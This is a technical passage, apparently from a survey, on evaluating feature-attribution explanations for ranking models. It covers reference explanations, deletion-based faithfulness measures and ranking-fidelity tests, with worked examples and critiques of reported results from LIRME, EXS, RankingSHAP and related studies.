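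A reference should therefore come from the model that the method explains. Rahnama and Bütepage take theirs from decision trees, whose workings anyone can read. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a document's features. Each point in the tree has a value, which is the average relevance of the training documents that reach it. The tree's prediction for a document is the value at the end of that document's path.

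Take an invented document that passes through four tests:

| Test | Result | Average relevance before | Average relevance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title score above 10? | Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Body score above 15? | Yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Address shorter than 50 characters? | No | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Body score above 20? | Yes | 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.10 |

Rahnama and Bütepage derive two references from such a path. The first, which they call impurity-based, credits each feature with the changes that its tests produce. The title score gets 0.30, the body score 0.20 and the address length −0.15. Together with the starting value of 0.40, these add up to the prediction of 0.75. (Impurity usually means how mixed the training examples at a point are, but this calculation uses their average.) The second, frequency-based reference gives each feature its share of the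 path's tests, so the body score gets 2/4 and the other two features get 1/4 each. Both references give zero to any feature that the path does not test.

The two references differ on which feature matters most, and they can also differ on which explanation method is better. For the MQ2008 document mentioned earlier, LIRME beat EXS on Spearman's correlation by 0.39 to 0.30 with the frequency-based reference, but EXS won by 0.49 to 0.40 with the impurity-based one.

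Even an exact record of a tree's tests does not determine how much each feature contributed. The invented ranker from earlier gives a passage 0.98 if it contains both "thai" and "life" and zero otherwise. If all four combinations of the two words are equally common, the average score is 0.245. A tree that tests for "thai" first moves from 0.245 to 0.49 and then to 0.98, so "thai" gets 0.245 and "life" gets 0.49. A tree that tests for "life" first swaps these contributions, although it makes the same prediction for every passage. LIRME and EXS use only predictions, so they would give both trees the same explanation, which could not match both references. Rahnama and Bütepage acknowledge a related bias, citing earlier work that found the impurity-based method favours features tested deep in the tree.

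References can contain plain mistakes too. In their worked example, Rahnama and Bütepage count one change of −0.074 twice, for two features. The starting value and the importances then add up to 0.515 instead of the 0.659 that the tree predicts. If the code behind their experiment does the same, some of its impurity-based references are wrong.

The experiment covered 1,963 query-document pairs from MQ2008. Rahnama and Bütepage (2022) explained a decision tree with at most four tests per path and a LambdaMART ranker that combined three deeper trees. The table gives the average agreement with each reference. AUC measures how well an explanation identifies the reference's top features, with 0.5 expected by chance.

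| Model | Measure | LIRME, impurity | EXS, impurity | LIRME, frequency | EXS, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AUC | 0.652 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.680 |
| Decision tree | Spearman | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 0.300 |
| Decision tree | Euclidean | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.610 | 0.626 |
| LambdaMART | AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| LambdaMART | Spearman | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
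| LambdaMART | Euclidean | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.730 |

EXS scored higher on every measure for the decision tree. For LambdaMART, the paper's text says LIRME scored higher on every measure, but its table shows a higher AUC for EXS with both references. LIRME's leads of 0.002 and 0.007 in Spearman's correlation are too small to mean much. The results also vary a lot between documents. The standard deviation of the LambdaMART correlations is about 0.15, so if they are normally distributed, roughly a fifth of the explanations correlate negatively with the reference. Rahnama and Bütepage argue that explanation methods should detect such cases and return no explanation for them.

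They call the Spearman correlations negligible, which is too harsh for the decision tree. MQ2008 has 46 features, so at least 42 of them tie at zero in every reference. An explanation that gives all 46 features different weights has to put those 42 in some order, and any order counts against it. If tied features share an average rank, which is the usual convention, the highest possible correlation is 0.49 for a path that tests four features and only 0.25 for a path that tests one. Weighting the tree's paths by their share of the training documents gives an average limit of about 0.38. An average of 0.30 is not far below that. (LIRME can escape the limit, because its lasso penalty sets some weights to exactly zero.)

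Euclidean similarity has the opposite problem, because it is high when most numbers in both lists are close to zero, which is nearly always true here. Rahnama and Bütepage found that Euclidean similarity to the frequency-based reference rises with the length of the path, but they could not explain why. A likely reason is that a longer path brings the reference closer to any explanation whose weights are near zero. When a path tests a single feature, the reference gives that feature a weight of 1, so an explanation consisting entirely of zeros is at a distance of 1 from it. When a path tests four features once each, the reference gives each a weight of 0.25, and the distance is only 0.5.

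The LambdaMART results are also limited because the ranker was very poor. Its NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, was about 0.066. The comparison is still valid, since a path through a bad ranker records what that ranker did, but it may not apply to rankers that anyone would use.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues later repeated the frequency comparison with a much better LambdaMART, which had an NDCG of 0.79 for the top ten results on MQ2008. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. SHAP had the highest average at 0.57, LIRME reached 0.46, the three versions of EXS ranged from 0.23 to 0.45, and random explanations got −0.01. On the Web10K and Yahoo datasets, the best method was local permutation importance, with 0.53 and 0.58. It swaps in other values of one feature at a time and averages the size of the change in the ranker's score, without fitting a surrogate.

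Agreement was much higher for the later ranker than for the three-tree one, even though the later ranker was more complex. This counts against the 2022 paper's idea that agreement falls as the model becomes more complex. Agreement may have been higher partly because a model with many trees tests many more features, which leaves fewer tied at zero.

### Models that add up separate parts

The order of tests is not a problem in an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Logistic regression, the simplest common example, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and converts the total into a probability. OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods, uses these coefficients as its reference.

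Even here the researcher has to decide what importance means. Suppose feature A has a coefficient of 3 and is 0.1 above its average in a given document, while feature B has a coefficient of 1 and is 2 above its average. Judged by coefficients, A is three times as important as B, but compared with an average document, A adds only 0.3 to the score and B adds 2. The coefficients show how sensitive the model is to each feature, and the added amounts show what raised this document's score. An explanation method that correctly reports one can score badly if the reference is the other.

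In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues applied the idea to a neural additive ranker, which has a small neural network for each feature. A document's score is the sum of the networks' outputs, so those outputs serve as the reference. The researchers trained the ranker on 100 features from the Yahoo dataset and explained the documents it ranked second and tenth for each of 20 queries, with sample sizes from 500 to 5,000. They tested LIRME, EXS, LIME, SHAP and four new versions of LIME that make the altered copies in different ways.

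Hardly any method did better than chance on rank-biased overlap. For second-ranked documents, random explanations scored 0.19 to 0.21, and almost every method scored between 0.18 and 0.24. The binary version of EXS was clearly below chance, at 0.11 to 0.15. With only 20 documents per comparison, a lead of a few hundredths is weak evidence that a method is better than chance. For tenth-ranked documents, random explanations tied for the top score at the two smallest sample sizes.

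A second measure separated the methods better. It compares the top k features of the explanation and the reference for every k and combines the results. Random explanations of the second-ranked documents scored 1.85 to 1.93, and LIRME scored 1.98 or 1.99. The score of the new version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to each feature rose from 2.36 with 500 copies to 2.44 with 2,000 and then levelled off. LIRME and SHAP did not improve with more copies, which suggests that sampling error was not limiting their scores.

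Agreement also depended on the document's position. Rahnama and colleagues write that most methods did better on documents in tenth place, but their tables show the reverse for the best methods on this second measure. For example, with 2,000 altered copies, the noise-based version scored 2.44 on documents in second place and 2.30 on those in tenth. They attribute the effect of position to the binary labels that the new versions take from EXS. Few altered copies of a highly ranked document score above the threshold, so the surrogate has few positive examples to learn from. Adding artificial examples of the rarer label helped only a little.

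The explanations may have been correct despite their near-chance scores. Suppose the network for the title score outputs 2.0 for any title score above 10, and a document has a title score of 20. The reference gives the title an importance of 2.0, perhaps the largest of all. But small changes around 20 don't affect the output, so a surrogate fitted to slightly altered copies of the document gives the title a weight of about zero, which is also accurate. The reference is also not unique, since adding 1 to one network's output and subtracting 1 from another's changes the reference without changing any document's score.

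### A ranker with rules written in advance

Researchers can also write the model themselves. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand simulated a system that ranks job candidates. It converts each candidate's grade to a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds scores for skills and experience. It multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job's requirements. They also built in two biases. Graduates of one university are exempt from the penalty for missing requirements, and graduates of another have their total multiplied by 0.7.

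In their example of the second bias, a qualified candidate from the disadvantaged university has 0.8 for experience, 0.6 for skills and a converted grade of 0.87, for a total of 2.27. That total would rank first among the four candidates, but the bias cuts it to 1.59, which puts the candidate third, just behind someone with 1.67. A good explanation of this ranking should give the university more importance than it has in a ranking without this bias.

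Heuss and colleagues compared three methods on five such scenarios. Their method, RankingSHAP, explains the order of the whole list. It replaces the same features of every candidate with values from other candidates, ranks the list again, and uses Kendall's tau to measure how closely the new order matches the original. The second method was ordinary SHAP, which explains each candidate's score separately. The third was a greedy search that selects up to two features without weighting them.

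Only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance in the scenario with the disadvantaged candidate than in the ordinary one. It was also the only method to do so when candidates came from countries with different grading scales, where the university is needed to interpret the grade. When all candidates met the requirements, RankingSHAP and the greedy search correctly treated the requirements as irrelevant to the order, but SHAP still ranked them as the most important feature.

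However, the program's rules don't specify how much the university mattered in a given list, so Heuss and colleagues estimated by hand what a good explanation should show. Their estimates are sensible, but they concern the order of the list, which is what RankingSHAP explains. SHAP's answer in the scenario where everybody qualified is right as an explanation of the scores, because meeting the requirements makes each candidate's score ten times what it would otherwise be.

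For real datasets, Heuss and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory, as a numerical reference. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature's real value replaces a random one, over all combinations of the other features. With 46 features there are about 35 trillion combinations, so they estimated the values from 65,536 samples.

RankingSHAP agreed with the reference far more closely than the other methods did. On MQ2008, it placed the reference's three most important features an average of 0.1 positions from their correct ranks. The next best method, an adaptation of LIME to whole rankings, was off by 1.2 positions, SHAP by 2.7 and random explanations by 21.1. On a larger dataset with 136 features, RankingSHAP was off by 0.7 positions and the next best method by 13.2.

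This comparison mostly tests how closely RankingSHAP estimates the Shapley values, because the reference estimates the same values from a larger sample. It confirms that RankingSHAP's smaller sample is large enough, but a method that defines importance differently would have scored worse even if it described the ranker perfectly. Heuss and colleagues advise caution with the results because the exact values are infeasible to compute. They also found that the reference changes with the choice of background data (the documents that supply the replacement values), and that drawing more samples did not remove this variation.

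### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion provides a reference even for rankers whose internal workings no one can interpret. Agarwal measures a word's importance by deleting it from the passage and dividing the change in the ranker's score by the number of occurrences deleted. Unlike the list with "songkran", this reference contains only words from the passage, and it changes when the ranker changes.

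The division is meant to be fair to words that occur once, but it can mislead. Suppose deleting both occurrences of "thai" lowers a score by 0.48, and deleting the only occurrence of "life" lowers it by 0.30. After the division, "thai" gets 0.24 and ranks below "life", although removing "thai" from the passage lowers the score more.

Deleting words one at a time also gives the wrong importance to words that work together. If a ranker needs only one of "everyday" and "life", deleting either changes nothing, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero. If a ranker scores 0.98 only when "thai" and "life" are both present, deleting either removes the whole 0.98. The two importances then add up to 1.96, twice the score they are supposed to account for.

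The average tau of 0.16 between EXS and occlusion is therefore hard to interpret. It may reflect errors in EXS, errors in the reference, or the difference between deleting one word and deleting many. Agreement also varied widely within a single query, from −0.16 for one document to 0.69 for another. Because Agarwal compared only the order of EXS's top ten terms, two methods could agree on which ten words matter and still get a low tau.

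### When the reference leaves out valid explanations

A reference that contains only correct entries can still be unfair if it omits other correct ones. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on a different kind of explanation in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*. Their models answer school science questions by selecting facts that show why an answer is right. The standard dataset has one reference explanation per question, averaging six facts.

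One question is what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation contains the facts that roots are part of a plant and that plant roots inhibit erosion. A model instead selected the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. Automatic scoring gave this good explanation no credit because it shares no facts with the reference.

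To find out how common such cases were, Jansen and colleagues had experienced science teachers rate 126,000 pairs of questions and facts. The teachers found about 80,000 relevant facts that the references had left out, roughly four times as many as the references contained. The researchers then rescored three models, counting every fact the teachers considered important. One model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.63, moving it from last place to first. Some increase is automatic, because a longer list of accepted facts is easier to match, and this model had an advantage because it was trained on the teachers' ratings. Even so, scoring against the original references had missed most of what the model learned.

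The longer lists did not solve the problem either. Compared with teachers' judgments of whole explanations, automatic scoring with the new ratings still underestimated the relevance of the selected facts by up to 29% and the completeness of the explanations by up to 36%. There was also no single correct list, since two teachers rating the same fact on a four-point scale gave it the same rating only 61% of the time.

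These explanations justify an answer rather than describe how a model works, so the percentages don't apply to LIRME or EXS. But the same difficulty arises wherever a model has more than one sufficient reason for its output. If either "everyday" or "life" is enough for the ranker, then "thai, life" and "thai, everyday" are both accurate rationales, but if the reference contains only one of them, the other will be scored as half wrong.

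### From transparent models to opaque ones

Apart from relevant documents and occlusion, these references exist only because the model is simple enough to interpret directly or because its inputs are a short list of numeric features. But the rankers that most need explaining are neural networks that take text as input. Rahnama and Bütepage list this as the main limitation of their approach. They suspect that a method has to do reasonably well on simple models before it can explain complex ones.

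If that is right, a failure on a simple model is informative, provided that the reference measures the same thing as the explanation. Success is less informative. A linear surrogate should do well on a logistic regression because the two have the same form, but in a ranker that takes text as input, the effect of one word can depend on all the others, which a linear surrogate cannot represent.

Results do not carry over reliably even between two models that researchers can read. On the Yahoo dataset, LIME agreed with LambdaMART's decision paths better than LIRME or SHAP did, with an average tau of 0.52 against 0.45 for each of the others. On the neural additive ranker, trained on a selection of features from the same dataset, LIME was barely distinguishable from random explanations. The two experiments used different references as well as different models. The LambdaMART reference is based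 on counts of the tests on a decision path, and the neural additive reference is based on the outputs of small networks. Either difference could explain the reversal, and neither experiment shows how LIME would do on a search company's own ranker.

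## Does the model behave as the explanation implies?

Researchers can't read the correct feature importances directly from a neural ranker, but if they have access to it, they can give it new inputs and record the scores. If an explanation lists "thai" and "life" as the reasons for a passage's score, the score should stay high when only those words remain and fall when a researcher deletes them. These tests need no reference explanation or relevance judgments.

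Testing whether a model behaves as an explanation implies requires deciding what the explanation claims, because it can be right on one reading and wrong on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a rationale has two natural readings. It can mean that the output depends on the selected words, or that those words are enough to produce it. A reader can likewise take the numbers in an attribution as a prediction of how far the score will move, or only as an order of importance.

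### Keeping or deleting the selected words

The best-known tests of rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the input x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the deleted words. Sufficiency is the probability lost when everything except the rationale is deleted, so a low value is good.

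Suppose that three words affect a ranker's score for a passage, as in this invented example:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| thai, life, fun | 0.90 |
| thai, life | 0.85 |
| thai, fun | 0.60 |
| life, fun | 0.40 |
| thai | 0.50 |
| life | 0.30 |
| fun | 0.20 |
| none | 0.10 |

The rationale "thai, life" has a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The rationale "thai, fun" is worse on both measures, with a sufficiency of 0.30 and a comprehensiveness of 0.60.

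Sufficiency and comprehensiveness lead to opposite conclusions when words duplicate each other. If a ranker needs only one of "everyday" and "life", keeping "life" alone preserves the score, so its sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Deleting "life" also preserves the score, so its comprehensiveness is 0, a poor result. Both results are accurate because "life" is enough to produce the score but isn't necessary for it.

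To test an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turned it into a rationale by taking the words with the highest weights, and averaged the results over several cut-offs. They compared three ways of weighting words. Attention uses the network's internal weights for combining words, the gradient measures how much the output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly, and LIME fits a surrogate. The table shows the results for a film-review classifier and how well each method agreed with passages that people had marked as evidence.

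| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both tests of the model. A benchmark that scored only agreement with people would have ranked LIME last of the three real methods. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check, attention was hardly better than random weights, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 compared with 0.034 and the same sufficiency of 0.122.

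These scores can only be interpreted by comparing them with the random row, because their size depends on the model. On a dataset of medical articles where the classifier performed poorly, no method had a comprehensiveness above 0.05. Some sufficiency scores there were negative, which means the classifier was more confident when given a fragment of an article than when given all of it.

A researcher cannot delete a numeric feature from a model that requires a value for it. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) instead adds random noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in the output. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same to all the other features, and for PGU a small change is good.

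### Predicting how much the score will change

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the weights in an attribution once the cut-off has selected the words. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the weights themselves. Their infidelity is the average squared error when somebody uses the attribution to forecast changes in the output:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

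Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, f is the model, and I is a random change to the input. If the change deletes words, Σ Iᵢφᵢ is the sum of the deleted words' attributions, and the part in square brackets is the drop in score. Zero is a perfect result.

The three-word ranker from earlier now has two competing attributions. Attribution A gives "thai" 0.50, "life" 0.30 and "fun" 0.05. Attribution B gives them 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15.

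| Deleted | Drop in score | Forecast from A | Forecast from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| thai | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| life | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| fun | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| thai, life | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| thai, fun | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| life, fun | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If the researcher deletes one word at a time, A has an infidelity of 0 and B has 0.005. Deleting two at a time reverses the scores. The ranker and the attributions are the same in both tests, so which one scores better depends only on the deletions the researcher chose.

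Yeh and colleagues proved general results of this kind. Occlusion, which produced attribution A, has the lowest possible infidelity when each change removes one feature. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature, and Shapley values are best for a particular mix of deletions of different sizes. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula unifies many methods. It also makes infidelity an unfair way to compare those methods, since a method built from the same changes as the test has an advantage. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, extend this criticism to other measures that use artificial inputs near the original. A researcher could guarantee an attribution the best score by fitting it to the inputs the test uses.

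The choice of changes therefore needs a non-mathematical justification, which the purpose of the explanation sometimes provides. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that the official guidance describes two acceptable ways to find them: comparing the applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. An applicant might fall furthest behind the first group on payment history and furthest behind the second on income. Both reasons would be faithful to the lender's model, but the first is probably more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time.

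Faithfulness correlation drops the requirement that the forecasts have the right size. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as the correlation, over sets S of a fixed number of features, between the summed attributions and the drop in output:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

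The baseline is the value that stands in for a missing feature. Bhatt and colleagues list several options, including an input for which the model's output is near zero, the average of the training data, and values from a generative model. For words, deletion is the simplest choice. For pairs of words in the example above, the correlation is 1 for attribution B and 0.97 for attribution A.

Because correlation ignores size, it is useful for evaluating methods such as EXS, whose weights are not in the units of the ranker's score. Infidelity would penalize EXS heavily for this difference in units.

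But correlation can also stay high when the weights are wrong. If we subtract 0.30 from every weight in attribution A, "thai" has 0.20, "life" has 0 and "fun" has −0.25. Every pair's total falls by the same 0.60, so the correlation is still 0.97. A user would wrongly conclude that "life" has no effect and that "fun" lowers the score. Infidelity over the same pairs rises from 0.005 to 0.365. The shift would also show up in the correlation if we mixed sets of different sizes.

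Both measures usually rely on sampling. The Thai-life passage has 31 distinct words, which form 169,911 possible sets of five, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of these sets may not give an accurate estimate. A faithfulness score therefore has its own sampling error, in addition to any sampling error in the explanation.

### Testing an explanation of a whole ranking

A search engine's output is an order of documents, so a natural test checks whether the order survives. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, explain a ranking with a small set of numeric features. They call the explanation valid if the ranker produces nearly the same order from those features alone, and complete if it cannot do so from the remaining ones:

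validity = τ(ranking from the selected features, original ranking)

completeness = −τ(ranking from the other features, original ranking)

Here τ is Kendall's tau. These are the ranking counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a high value is good for both.

Singh and colleagues tested five-feature explanations on MQ2008, the benchmark with 46 features. They compared random features, the top SHAP features for the first-ranked document, and features chosen by their own greedy search, which adds one feature at a time to preserve the order of as many document pairs as possible. The rankers were a linear model, the neural network RankNet, and LambdaMART.

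| Ranker | Validity: random | Validity: SHAP | Validity: greedy | Completeness: random | Completeness: SHAP | Completeness: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.299 | −0.155 | 0.039 | −0.013 |
| RankNet | 0.237 | 0.381 | 0.616 | −0.718 | −0.517 | −0.623 |
| LambdaMART | 0.041 | 0.124 | 0.361 | −0.305 | −0.068 | −0.162 |

The greedy search does much better than SHAP on validity, but it optimizes for validity, and SHAP was explaining one document's score, not the whole ranking. SHAP does better on completeness for all three rankers.

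For RankNet, the five greedy features reproduce the model's ranking with a tau of 0.616, and the 41 features left out reproduce it with a tau of 0.623. The first number alone therefore doesn't show that RankNet ranks mainly by those five features.

The likely cause is that many of the features measure nearly the same thing. For one query, SHAP chose five text-matching scores, including two for the text of links to the page, and reached a validity of 0.27. The greedy search reached 1.00 by replacing some of these with less redundant features, such as PageRank, which measures how many important pages link to a page. Leaving out redundant features makes room for useful ones, but the features left out then include near-copies of the chosen ones, which lowers completeness.

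A short explanation with high validity may exist even when the greedy search doesn't find one. When Singh and colleagues tried every possible set of three features, the best sets had an average validity of 0.80 for the linear model, 0.86 for RankNet and 0.76 for LambdaMART, much higher than the greedy search achieved with five features. However, the exhaustive search chose the best of 15,180 sets for each query, and MQ2008's rankings are short, so some sets probably reproduced the order by chance.

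### Ranking documents from their rationales

Mean Rank Correlation (MRC) applies the same idea to text. Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, replace each of the top k documents with its own rationale, have the ranker score these extracts, and sort them:

MRC = average over queries of τ(original ranking, ranking from rationales)

Although Pandian and colleagues call this consistency, it measures whether the rationales are sufficient to reproduce the ranking.

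The experiment used BM25 and four neural rankers on 54 queries from MS MARCO, with both passages, which average 3.4 sentences, and full documents, which average 55.7. Among the neural rankers, ColBERT compares the query and the passage word by word, using separate numerical representations of each. TCT-ColBERT compresses each text into a single representation, while MonoT5 and MonoElectra read the query and passage together.

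The rationales for every ranker came from an occlusion method. They were one sentence for documents, and either one sentence or six five-word windows for passages. The table gives results for the top ten, using NDCG to measure how well each model ranks passages.

| Ranker | NDCG, passages | MRC, passages (sentence) | MRC, passages (word windows) | MRC, documents (sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
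| BM25 | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.303 | 0.166 |
| ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.206 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| MonoT5 | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.213 |
| MonoElectra | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.264 | 0.249 |

MonoElectra ranks passages best, but ColBERT has a higher MRC with sentence rationales, 0.450 against 0.417. Pandian and colleagues conclude that the most effective ranker is not necessarily the easiest to explain. This is plausible, especially because ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT rank equally well but have very different MRCs. But the gap between ColBERT and MonoElectra is weak evidence for it. The taus of randomly shuffled lists of ten have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the taus here vary as much from query to query, an average over 54 queries has a standard error of 0.034, about the size of the gap.

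Pandian and colleagues also write that greater complexity mostly makes explanations less consistent. This holds for word windows in the top ten, where BM25 scores higher than every neural ranker. In the top 50, however, MonoElectra scores 0.130 and BM25 scores 0.123. With sentence rationales, ColBERT and MonoElectra score higher than BM25 on passages, and BM25 scores lowest on documents.

Pandian and colleagues stress that MRC compares rankers under one fixed explanation method and does not measure how good that method is. A low score can therefore mean that the method suits a ranker badly. For example, if two sentences in a passage each answer the query, occlusion may miss both and select a third that matters little, giving the ranker a low MRC even though its behaviour is simple. For passages, the method also uses the absolute change in score, so it can select text that lowered the passage's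 score.

Tau also treats all pairs alike, even when their scores barely differ. In the Thai-life ranking, three passages had almost the same high score and the other seven scored close to zero. Of the 45 pairs, 24 have scores less than 0.01 apart. If the rationales kept the top three above the rest but shuffled the order within each group, tau would average 21/45, or 0.47. That is about ColBERT's score, even though the rationales would have preserved the only large difference in the ranking.

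### Rebuilding the order with a simpler ranker

Another way to test an explanation is to rank documents with it and compare the order with the original model's. In 2020, Jaspreet Singh and Avishek Anand explained a neural ranking with a set of words that express the apparent intent behind a query. A simple ranker such as BM25 sorts the documents using the query plus these words, and the explanation scores well if the order matches the neural ranker's. For the Thai-life query, the added words might be "culture", "fun" and "customs". If the two orders are close, these words describe what the neural ranker seems to favour.

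The fidelity measures for Rank-LIME and RankSHAP use only the attribution, without BM25. Rank-LIME adapts LIME to whole rankings. RankSHAP credits each word with its average effect on NDCG, using the ranker's own scores when there are no relevance judgments. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025) add up the attributions of the words in each document, sort the documents by these totals, and calculate Kendall's tau between this order and the ranker's. A weighted version gives more weight to pairs of documents that are further apart.

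Suppose the attributions are 0.5 for "thai", 0.3 for "life" and 0.1 for "fun". Document A contains "thai" and "life", B contains "thai" and "fun", and C contains only "life". Their totals are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives the order A, B, C. If the ranker's order was A, C, B, one of the three pairs is wrong and fidelity is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Weighted fidelity is higher, at (1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.5, because the wrong pair, B and C, are neighbours in the ranker's order and so count for less.

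Chowdhury and colleagues sampled 250 queries from each of two collections and used the seven most important words from each explanation. These are their results for a ranker built on the language model BERT, on MS MARCO:

| Method | Fidelity, top 10 | Weighted fidelity, top 10 | Fidelity, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
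| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

RankSHAP's score of 0.59 means it orders about 80% of pairs correctly. It also did best on the other rankers and on the news collection. For every real method, the weighted scores are lower than the unweighted ones. This is odd, because documents far apart in a ranking should be easier to order than neighbours. Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss this.

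Even a perfect explanation may be unable to score 1. RankSHAP's fidelity for BM25's top ten was only 0.63, although BM25 is a transparent formula, the only words it looks at are the query's, and most of those would fit into a list of seven. BM25 also uses how often each word occurs and how long the document is, whereas this measure records only whether a word is present. The top ten documents probably all contain most of the query's words, so presence alone can hardly separate them.

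These tests have the advantage of comparing orders of real, complete documents. But they only show that an explanation can reproduce the ranker's order on those documents. If every highly ranked passage about Thai life also mentioned Bangkok, an explanation listing "bangkok" would reproduce the order well, even if the word had no effect on the ranker. Deleting "bangkok" from a passage would reveal the mistake, so researchers still use deletion despite its own serious flaw.

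### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion is a flawed test because it produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Keeping only the first three EXS terms reduces the Thai-life passage to "life thai fun". If a neural ranker gives this a low score, the missing words may have been important, or the ranker may simply handle three isolated words poorly. The sufficiency formula gives the same number in both cases.

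Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal set out this objection in detail in 2021. An ordinary model isn't trained to handle text with parts missing, so its output for such text depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the network's random initial weights. Two models that behave identically on real text could therefore get different explanations and different faithfulness scores. Readers expect an explanation to concern the evidence in the input and don't expect these arbitrary factors to influence it.

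Pandian and colleagues found higher MRCs for sentences than for word windows, and one explanation they give is that neural rankers favour well-formed text. BM25 ignores word order and grammar, but its MRC still drops by 0.10 when windows replace sentences, so broken grammar cannot be the whole explanation. The drop is 0.15 to 0.17 for ColBERT, MonoT5 and MonoElectra, and the extra 0.05 to 0.07 could be a reaction to the windows' broken grammar. But TCT-ColBERT's MRC drops by the same 0.10 as BM25's, and the windows and sentences also contain different amounts of text.

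The problem is worse when the explanation method itself uses altered inputs, as LIME, EXS and occlusion do. If a ranker scores fragments oddly, the method counts this as importance, and a deletion test on similar fragments then confirms it. Rawal and colleagues conclude that the score for an explanation of a real input should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones.

That principle is too strict for some purposes. A search company may well want to know how its ranker treats strange text, because spammers write it to rank highly. But the ranker's reaction to "life thai fun" is mostly irrelevant to a user who asks why an ordinary passage ranked first.

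### Retraining, better replacements and real neighbours

One remedy is to train a new model on the altered inputs. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for image classifiers in 2019. ROAR deletes the features that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on such images, the fall can't be explained by their being unlike its training data. Retraining had a large effect. A classifier retrained on images with a random 90% of their pixels removed still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 77% on intact images.

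But ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original ranker relies on "life" and ignores "everyday", and the two words usually occur together. After the researcher deletes "life" everywhere, a new ranker can learn to use "everyday" and do just as well. The researcher would then conclude that "life" is unimportant, although the original ranker depended on it. The test shows which features the task requires, which may differ from those a given model uses. It also takes a lot of computation, since comparing four explanation methods at five levels of deletion requires 20 rounds of training.

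Hase and colleagues instead recommend training the model on partly masked inputs from the start, so that the model being tested is the one in use. This works for a company that is still building its ranker but not for an auditor who receives a finished one. F-Fidelity, which Xu Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise that requires less training. It briefly trains a copy of the finished model on inputs with random parts missing, then limits the deletions in the test to amounts that were covered in that training. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method, but it may still behave differently from the original model.

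ROAD (remove and debias), from Yao Rong and colleagues in 2022, avoids retraining the model by using better replacements for the removed pixels. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to notice. But a good replacement can restore the information that the researcher meant to remove. Yeh and colleagues observed that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they deleted whole squares. Text has the same problem, since a language model asked to fill the gap in "the daily ___ of Thai people" would probably restore the deleted word, "life".

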